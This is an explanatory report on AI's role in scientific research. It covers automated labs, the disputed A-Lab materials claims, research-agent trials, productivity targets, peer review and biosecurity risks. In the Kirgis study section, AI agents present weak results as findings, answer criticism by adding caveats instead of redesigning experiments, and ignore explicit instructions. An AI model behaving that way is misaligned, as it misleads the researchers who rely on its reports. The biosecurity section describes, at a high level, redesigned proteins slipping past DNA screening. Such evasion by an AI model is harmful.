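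In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein. They used cell-free synthesis, in which the machinery that builds proteins works in a test tube instead of a living cell. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After testing about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, the companies reported a cost 40 per cent below the previous best.

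This closed loop ran on a scale no human team could match by hand, but people still set the goal, loaded the chemicals, improved the procedures and watched over the equipment. The companies demonstrated the improvement on only one protein. It was fluorescent, which suits automation because its glow gives a quick measure of how much the mixture has produced. Both companies sell the technology they were testing, so it would be valuable for an outside laboratory to repeat the work with a different protein.

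### What went wrong at Berkeley's A-Lab?

The measurement is harder to interpret in the best-known result from a US national laboratory. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Gerbrand Ceder, reported in *Nature* that their autonomous A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. They described these materials as novel.

The targets were crystals that calculations had predicted would be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed a recipe for each one. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and put the product in an X-ray machine. If the software did not find enough of the target in the product, an active-learning program suggested another recipe.

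The weak point was the step in which software used X-ray patterns to identify what the robots had made. When X-rays pass through a powdered crystal, they scatter off its regular layers of atoms and produce a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with those calculated for known or predicted crystals, and adjusts the calculated patterns to match it as closely as possible. A good match suggests that the material is present, but different structures can produce very similar patterns.

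Suppose the calculation predicts a crystal in which two metals, A and B, occupy separate positions in a regular order. In a furnace the two may mix at random, especially if their atoms are similar in size. The strongest diffraction peaks can look almost the same for both versions, and the ordered crystal may differ only in a few faint extra peaks. If the software checks for the ordered version and gives little weight to the missing peaks, it will report success. Chemists may have known the disordered version for decades, in which case the misidentification also produces a false claim of novelty.

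Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts within days of publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then examined each reported product and concluded in a 2024 paper that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and the predictions had neglected disorder in the crystal structures.

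Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what a laboratory could do by itself. That is a narrower claim than the discovery of 41 materials. The robots did run for 17 days and make compounds. The critics recommend that the next such laboratory include disordered structures among the possible answers and improve its automated analysis before relying on it. Until then, an experienced crystallographer has to examine the patterns, which takes far longer than producing them.

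### Analysing data

Analysis is easier to automate when the data already exist and someone knows what the answer should look like. Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce results that the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had spent weeks coding for a paper, according to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* (2026). Schwartz already had the correct results, so he could check Claude's at a glance.

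He then used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. In particle physics, the toolkit computed 30 complex integrals, 15 of them new. The same equations recur in other subjects, and within three months he had 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, from forest ecology to genetics, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. Many of the results were technically correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one result would probably "be met with a shrug", and helped him turn it into a better model.

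Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to accept them in unfamiliar ones. Because his account appeared on Anthropic's research site, these criticisms are more credible than the praise.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris worries that AI agents will produce false results. In an article relayed by the Russian outlet Mosregtoday, he argues that agents can already find new answers in large open datasets within minutes, but that thousands of them searching the same data will also find patterns that are there by chance. Many sciences accept a 5 per cent chance that a test of a false idea will give a positive result. If 1,000 agents each tested one false idea, about 50 would have a positive result to publish. A reader who saw only those 50 papers could not tell how many tests had failed, so more papers would not necessarily mean more knowledge.

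### Two whole studies

A complete study requires all these steps and the judgement to connect them. Developers have often tested this ability by sending AI-written papers to conferences. A successor to the AI Scientist program submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptance is partly luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of those accepted would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

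Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, both submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

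| Criterion | Study of AI personas | Study of TabPFN, a model for tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credits unspent.

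Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit.

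Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the main cause was probably not Claude or its set-up. Newer models may do better, and AI companies that hope to automate their own research are counting on this.

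### Why checking matters so much

The strong results have something in common: someone could check them cheaply. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose it costs *g* to generate a candidate, such as a proof or a recipe, and *c* to check it, and that a share *p* of candidates turn out to be right. The average cost of a confirmed result is

cost = (*g* + *c*)/*p*

If generating a candidate costs $3, checking it is free and 30 per cent of candidates are right, each confirmed result costs $10. If every check needs a $1,000 experiment, each confirmed result costs about $3,340, and generating candidates for free would save only $10. Reducing that cost substantially would require a model that is right more often or a cheaper experiment.

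The check must also be reliable. If a check accepts every correct candidate and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted results that are correct is

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one candidate in ten is correct, a check that passes every correct candidate and 1 per cent of the wrong ones produces a list that is about 92 per cent correct. If it passes 20 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 36 per cent of the list is correct. The proof checker Lean is extremely reliable at checking whether a proof follows. A-Lab's software took few resources to run but, according to critics, accepted many wrong identifications.

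Quick checks also help during training. Developers can let a model attempt thousands of problems and reward the attempts that pass, which they cannot easily do if each answer takes a month to test in a laboratory.

Another possible explanation for the gap between fields is that mathematics is written down and requires no physical work, so language models might be expected to do well at it. But AI research is also done on computers, and agents' results there vary with the task. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. Agents failed when they were given an open question and no score to improve. The open-ended tasks were also longer and vaguer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how hard the results are to check, but it does count against the idea that agents will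 succeed at a task just because it involves only text and code.

Human scientists often have to proceed without a decisive check. Dwarkesh Patel, in *How science actually progresses*, gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth orbits the Sun. His theory implied that the stars would appear to shift during the year, but no one managed to measure this until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted the idea on other grounds. In the two whole studies, the agents did badly at something close to this weighing of incomplete evidence.

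National programmes may gain more from spending on testing ideas than on generating them. The free model credits that companies have promised to Genesis reduce the cost of generating ideas, which is already low. Robots, instruments and measurements like OpenBind's can reduce the cost of testing them, but even these do little to speed up the slowest tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI can propose many new drug molecules, but finding out whether they work still takes years of expensive clinical trials. Britain's 100-day target for drugs covers only the work before those trials.

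## Does AI make science more productive, or only produce more papers?

The Genesis Mission's central promise is to double the productivity of American research, but its leaders have not said how they will measure this. In the launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Department of Energy officials promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", meaning by late 2035. They gave no starting figure or unit, so they could count papers, patents, new drugs or economic growth.

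Darío Gil has since applied the goal to all American research and development. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that he wants to double the output of a "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". He runs only a small part of that research. El Español's *Innovar en lo inimaginable o morir* (2026) puts the funding of the department's national laboratories at about $20 billion a year, or 2 per cent of the trillion. If the laboratories doubled their output and everyone else carried on as before, the national total would rise by about 2 per cent, so the goal depends mostly on companies and universities.

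At an event in Chicago in November 2026, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define success by any single achievement, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Gil pointed to the 5,000 proposals, the 297 projects and the partners' $2.5 billion, all of which measure inputs to the mission. Kratsios offers a different test in the White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). In ten years, researchers should be able to say, "The vital questions I could not pursue then, I am free to pursue now." This is a good aim, but it wouldn't show whether AI was responsible, because a scientist might also feel freer in 2036 if she had a bigger grant.

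IFP wants the department to choose fewer goals and attach numbers to them. It notes that the nuclear energy challenge already aims to make schedules twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50 per cent. An auditor could check both targets, but meeting them would not show that research in general had become more productive.

### How fast would research have to improve?

Something that doubles in ten years grows by about 7.2 per cent a year, because 1.072 multiplied by itself ten times is 2. That would be enough if research productivity otherwise stayed level. But Bloom and colleagues, the economists who measured the falling productivity of chip research, estimate that research productivity across the whole American economy halves about every 13 years, a fall of roughly 5 per cent a year. AI and any other reforms would have to make up for that decline as well:

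2^(1/10) × 2^(1/13) ≈ 1.072 × 1.055 ≈ 1.13

The gross gain needed is therefore about 13 per cent a year. Over ten years, that would make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

This calculation works only if the department and the economists mean the same thing by productivity, and they may not. Bloom and colleagues mean economic growth per researcher. If a laboratory tests twice as many electrolytes per chemist, its productivity has doubled in the everyday sense, but the economists' figure doesn't change unless batteries start to improve faster. If officials count papers or drugs, they need a separate estimate of how those counts would have changed without AI.

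Measured productivity also depends on whether output is divided by the number of scientists or by spending. A laboratory that spent as much on AI as on its staff could double its output per scientist while its output per dollar stayed the same. Gil frames the goal in terms of the productivity of a trillion dollars, which implies the stricter measure, output per dollar.

### Why a tenfold speed-up may not double output

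AI does not speed up every part of research equally. Suppose it affects a share *p* of the work and makes that share *s* times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. It gives the following results for research.

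| Share of work that AI affects | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If AI makes part of the work ten times faster, that part must account for about 56 per cent of the work to double output, and about 79 per cent to reach the 3.4-fold gain. If AI speeds up less than half of the work, output cannot double, however large the speed-up.

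If a battery project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent making and testing materials, an AI system that did everything else ten times as fast would cut the project to 55 days. Making that system another hundred times faster would save fewer than five more days. If robots instead halved the laboratory time, the project would take 30 days, and a chemist could complete more than three times as many projects a year as without AI or robots.

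Some of the slow steps are hard to shorten. As El Español points out, a cell still needs time to divide and a new material still has to be made and tested, which is why Genesis includes robots and laboratories as well as computers. Other delays come from institutions. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, borrows a comparison with a motorway whose owners add lanes when the hold-up is at a tollbooth. Kratsios's claim that scientists spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork suggests that paperwork may be one such hold-up. If AI made all their other work ten times as fast, their output would still not quite double, though AI might also help with the paperwork.

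The formula can underestimate how much AI speeds up research, for two reasons. First, it treats research as a queue of tasks, but a chemist can start a second project while the first battery is charging and discharging, so she is limited by the number of test stations rather than the length of a test. Second, AI can make some of the slow work unnecessary. In the electrolyte search described earlier, active learning saved time by leaving nearly all of the candidates untested. The formula overestimates the speedup if faster writing and analysis make more work for other people, such as those who check the results.

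### What happens to scientists who adopt AI?

The largest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI, and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Most of these used older machine-learning methods, because the period includes only a few years of systems like ChatGPT.

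Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

AI probably did not cause all of this. By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to take over about two-thirds of the work to triple output, even if it did its part instantly. More plausibly, productive, well-funded groups were also quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists who started from similar positions, which makes some real effect more likely, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

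The results for science as a whole were less encouraging. To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with similar papers close together. They took a batch of *n* papers with positions *p*₁ to *pₙ*, found their average position *c*, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

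knowledge extent = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖

By this measure, batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields. The best explanation found was that AI research concentrates on topics with plenty of data. Neither a topic's earlier impact nor its priority for funders explained the pattern.

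Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. In a new field, researchers usually build on and argue with each other's work. Around a popular AI paper, many groups seem to use the same method without taking much notice of one another, and some end up doing nearly the same study. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds".

The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much, and AI papers could not have caused such a change because they make up fewer than one paper in a hundred. The measure may also exaggerate the difference, since it could place two papers close together because both abstracts mention neural networks, even if one is about earthquakes and the other about tumours. Some overlap is also useful, because it tests whether earlier results hold up. The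 link with data is more worrying for governments, because national programmes choose fields partly for their good data and so could strengthen an existing tendency.

AI teams were also smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differed much less. Having fewer junior scientists may be efficient for an individual laboratory, but junior posts are also how a country trains the people who will later have to judge what AI produces.

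### More papers, and better-written ones

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the newer tools using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To find out who was using language models, they had one rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and noted how its word choices differed from the originals. They looked for the same differences in later abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after the first sign of use with that of similar authors who showed no sign of it.

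Among researchers who adopted AI, output rose by 36 per cent on the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53 per cent on bioRxiv, for biology, and by 60 per cent on SSRN, mostly for social science. The gain was largest, at up to 89 per cent, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest, at 24 to 46 per cent, for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that much of the help was with writing in English, which is a real benefit to good scientists who can otherwise lose weeks to writing in a second language.

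The bottleneck formula gives a reason to doubt that the 60 per cent rise in papers means these social scientists became 60 per cent more productive, as a government that counted papers might report. If language models had cut writing time to zero and changed nothing else, researchers would previously have had to spend between 27 and 37 per cent of their working time on writing to produce gains of this size. Some may have done so. Others may also have used the models for coding or reading, or published work they would previously have left unpublished.

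The method may also inflate the result. An author who posts five papers in a year gives the detector five chances to flag language-model use, so a productive year can itself make someone look like an adopter. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and do not claim to have shown causation. Their data also end before the reasoning models and agents that now do whole research steps became available, and they expect later systems to have much larger effects.

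Their most useful finding is that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of a language model, but a worse chance among papers with signs of one. They scored complexity by the length of sentences and words, and checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication within a year or so is a crude measure of quality, but the conference scores don't depend on how long a journal takes.

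Hao and colleagues found AI research concentrating on fewer topics, while Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters of language models cited a wider range of work, including more books, newer papers and less famous ones. Both findings can be true, although they seem to disagree. A language model can help a biologist find an obscure book, and she can still choose the same data-rich problem as everyone else.

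### The paper that MIT disowned

Neither study measures the number of useful discoveries, which the Genesis Mission is supposed to increase. A paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared to do so for about six months. It studied an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44 per cent more new materials, 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*.

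These figures covered AI's effect from the laboratory to the product, which is why people found them so persuasive. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* notes that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* reported on the work, and that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic".

Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor later took their doubts about the paper to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author had left MIT. Because of student privacy laws, it did not disclose the review's findings. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper, though not published in any journal, was already influencing projections of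 AI's effect on science.

After this episode, nobody should use those percentages or any forecast that relies on them, though it doesn't show that AI tools fail to help materials scientists. The remaining evidence is mostly about papers and citations, which are easy to count, and individual successes such as those in mathematics. There is much less evidence on whether whole organisations make more discoveries because they use AI.

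The case is also a warning about evidence in general, because an experienced economist was impressed by an unreliable study in his own subject. As far as anyone has said, AI had nothing to do with the problem. Scientists already had trouble catching unreliable work before language models made it quicker to write.

### Can peer review keep up?

Most journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which a few specialists, usually unpaid, read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. AI may help people write papers faster, but it does not increase the number of specialists who can review them. The machine-learning conference in Kusumegi's study needed about 28,000 reviews for its 7,243 submissions, or nearly four each. If submissions rose by half, the organisers would need about 14,000 more reviews.

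Reviewers can also no longer treat careful prose as weak evidence of careful research, because the most polished paper they receive may now be among the worst. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely instead on the author's reputation or university. If they do, the chemist in Seoul who gained from better English could be at a disadvantage again because fewer reviewers have heard of her laboratory.

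False citations are another burden, because a language model can invent a reference with plausible authors and a journal. Yian Yin, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, reports in UMass Amherst's *Research in the AI Era Seminar* that his group has found content invented by language models in the scientific record. The published study can't show how common invented citations are, because it counted only citations the team could confirm were real. Another co-author, Mathijs de Vaan, is working on the invented ones separately, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

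Invented references are easy to catch because publishers can look them up by computer. False results are harder to catch because a reviewer may need to reanalyse the data, as the dispute over A-Lab's materials showed. They can also do more damage now, because a wrong measurement in a dataset that developers use to train a scientific model can affect predictions for people who have never read the original paper.

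### Producing more and understanding less

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024) that AI could harm science even if its answers were mostly right. They describe three illusions. A scientist may think she understands something deeply because an AI system can predict it. She may think she is considering every possible hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools can test. And she may think the system has no point of view when it reflects the views of its makers and those in its data.

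Some fear that science will become a monoculture, in which most laboratories use the same few models and prefer the questions those models handle well. These laboratories would share the same blind spots, and mistakes would be harder to notice because few people would be working in a different way.

Messeri and Crockett drew on research in psychology and the social sciences and did not measure these illusions in laboratories that use AI. Hao's results fit their second illusion quite well, because research using AI was busier but narrower. There is less direct evidence for the first. The physicist Matthew Schwartz noticed himself accepting Claude's claims in unfamiliar fields, but he is only one person.

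Scientists have always depended on things they don't fully understand. Few biologists could build a microscope or derive the statistical tests they use, but they can ask someone who understands microscopes why an image looks wrong. There may be nobody who can explain why a large neural network made a particular prediction. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants a better electrolyte can test a mixture and sell it without knowing why it works, but a physicist who wants to know why needs more than a correct prediction.

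Mathematicians have given the most organised response. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) set out their concerns in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, after a conference in the Netherlands and eight months of drafting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

They warn that AI can write wrong arguments that look like proofs, which puts growing pressure on the review system. Computer-checked proofs don't remove the problem, because the formal statement can be wrong. They also complain that models often fail to credit the people whose ideas they use, and that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Their broadest concern is that people will start choosing problems because AI can solve them rather than because they matter.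 Hao and colleagues found something similar in the natural sciences, where researchers seemed to be drawn to topics with plenty of data.

The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to say which AI tools they used, to take full responsibility for what they publish, and to supply formal proofs where they can. It wants mathematical organisations and non-profit funders to support laboratories that are independent of industry, and governments to pay for public computing. It also advises policymakers, "Don’t believe the hype". The signatories have a professional interest in the standing of human mathematicians, and the declaration does not measure how often things go wrong. But later events have supported several of its points. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts four months after the declaration, without prior peer review, and withdrew three of them the next day. The Lean proof of the Riemann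 hypothesis passed independent checks but does not yet explain why the statement is true, and the declaration regards such an explanation as half the purpose of a proof.

### Using AI to check AI

The usual reply is that AI can read papers as well as write them. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that would look for inconsistent methods, verify claims and judge whether a result is new, but they say it is uncertain whether this would help or create new problems. There is some evidence that it could work, since AI reviewers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues spotted many of the faults that people found later.

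The usefulness of such a reviewer depends on what editors do with its reports. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of them seriously flawed, and an AI reviewer flags 80 of the flawed papers and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Asking specialists to examine those 170 papers first would be a good use of their time, but rejecting them all automatically would turn away 90 sound papers to stop 80 flawed ones. The AI would still miss 20 flawed papers in either case.

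Authors will also adapt, since they can run the same AI reviewer before they submit and revise until it finds no more problems. This helps if they fix their experiments, but the agents in Kirgis's test mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. If caveats are enough to pass the AI review, passing it will soon be as poor a guide to quality as good prose has become. The writer and the reviewer may also be versions of the same model and miss the same mistakes. Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion, such as rerunning the code or repeating an experiment in another laboratory, avoid that problem but cost more.

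### How could a government find out?

Britain is one of the few countries to pay for research on these effects as part of its national strategy. The UK government's Metascience Unit, which studies how research works, is funding 18 early-career fellowships on AI's effects on science. Their subjects include AI in peer review, AI summaries of existing evidence, artificial data, and the effects on researchers' productivity, creativity and wellbeing. The unit also plans a national survey of how researchers use AI. The government says that one of the hardest things still to achieve is reproducible evidence that AI can speed up discovery in ways that benefit scientists and the public.

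Surveys can show who uses AI and what they think of it, but people are poor judges of how much a tool has helped them. Finding out whether AI leads to more discoveries requires comparing similar groups with and without it. Governments are well placed to do this because they already ration access. Britain offers computing grants in several sizes, and the US Energy Department turned down about 16 of every 17 Genesis proposals. Officials could set aside the clearly best and worst applications, choose among the rest by lottery, and check after five years which teams had produced results that other laboratories could repeat. A lottery for computing time would test AI more directly than one for grants, since a grant also pays for staff and equipment.

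## Could automated research make biological and chemical weapons easier to build?

Automated research could probably make these weapons easier to build, though the evidence so far points more to people with training and money than to beginners. Much research in biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so a tool that speeds up work on a vaccine may also speed up work on a weapon. A chatbot might guide a beginner through unfamiliar laboratory work. A biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data to propose new proteins, genes or genomes, might give an expert something new to make. An automated laboratory might do the practical work for a remote customer. In biology, governments have concentrated on the purchase of made-to-order DNA, a step that many such projects share.

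### Advice to beginners

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether a model can help someone carry out an experiment. The measure that matters for security is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that measured uplift in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

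The participants spent eight weeks working alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than those figures suggest, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to a quarter or raising them 2.6-fold.

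There were signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping cells alive, against 55 per cent of the others. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the stage. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times, which would mean about nine people in 100 succeeding instead of nearly seven.

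Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. The models' mistakes also mattered. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models should give fewer wrong answers, even if they do little to improve manual skill.

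The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced systems could do. Newer models contain more knowledge, people are getting better at using them, and some systems now connect to specialised biology software. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and let participants do the steps separately. Someone working in secret would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, then make the steps work together.

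### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

AI companies also assess the danger themselves before they release a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

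In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports pre-release tests, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model between the two thresholds, with "some uncertainty". It gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1.

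The CB-1 judgement doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, in which beginners did no better with AI. Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models in the trial, and a company can reasonably apply safeguards before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. The judgement is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a beginner can now make a weapon.

The CB-2 judgement depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold, and the company changed the wording in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, the earlier version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that gives well-resourced groups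 significant help might have crossed the old threshold. An unchanged verdict of "below CB-2" therefore does not show that the danger has stayed the same.

Outsiders also find the verdict hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic relies on labour-intensive tests. As far as the reviewers know, the company last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026. Tests with human experts can be more realistic, but they are slow and expensive to repeat when a new model arrives every few months.

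### Tools that design viruses and proteins

An expert who already knows the basic techniques may want a chatbot's help with a design that nobody has made before. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They first reported the work in 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. Sixteen of the designed viruses worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

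These bacteriophages do not infect people, and similar ones might one day treat bacterial infections. The experiment shows that AI can help design a whole working virus, which is harder than designing one protein. It is much weaker evidence about human diseases, because bacteriophages have small genomes and a researcher can quickly see in a dish whether one kills bacteria. Nobody has an equally quick and safe way to test how a new virus would behave in people.

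Design tools for chemistry raise a similar problem. In 2022 scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had taken a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The company made none of them. Someone with such a list would still need to know how to make, store and use the chemicals, and many of the predictions may be wrong.

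The more immediate problem with biological design tools is that they might make it harder for companies that make DNA to detect dangerous orders. These companies' screening software mainly flags orders that resemble the genes of known pathogens and toxins. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. An AI-redesigned protein might therefore keep its function while its gene looks less like those the software checks for.

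A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested on computers whether redesigned proteins could get past screening software. Some did, Hindustan Times reports, but the software's makers had written and distributed repairs before the paper appeared. The study did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Computer security researchers often handle flaws in the same way, telling the people who can fix them before telling everyone else. It worked here because the companies cooperated. Design tools will keep improving, so someone will have to pay for new tests and further repairs, and make sure that suppliers install them.

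### Laboratories that work for remote customers

The robotic laboratory that Ginkgo connected to GPT-5 shows what a customer without practical skill could in principle buy. Ginkgo's staff still kept it running and could have noticed an odd request. As companies automate more of that work, fewer people will see what a customer is making.

The checks on such laboratories are uneven and come from several sources. American law requires any laboratory that holds the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, which also vets the people with access to them. The Genesis order requires officials to vet outside users of its platform. A laboratory that orders DNA has to pass its supplier's checks like any other customer. For less dangerous material, commercial laboratories mostly decide whom to serve and which experiments to refuse.

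A DNA supplier's check is less useful when a laboratory buys on someone else's behalf. The supplier's customer is the laboratory, which may have a good reputation, and the supplier may never learn who designed the experiment. The laboratory would have to establish that person's identity and purpose itself. It would also need to review the whole project, because the same routine step can be part of many kinds of research. This review could also catch some mistakes and unauthorised orders by AI agents.

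In September 2026, two Republican committee chairs in Congress wrote to the Department of Energy and the two main federal funders of science and medicine about gaps in biosecurity. They listed automated laboratories and the combination of biotechnology with AI among the emerging risks, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

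### How synthesis screening works

In synthesis screening, makers of DNA and RNA check what people order and who orders it. A scientist sends a supplier the sequence she wants as a string of letters. Software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and flags any worrying match. The supplier also checks whether the customer is who she claims to be and has a legitimate reason to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that the supplier then ships the order, delays it while staff ask questions, or refuses it.

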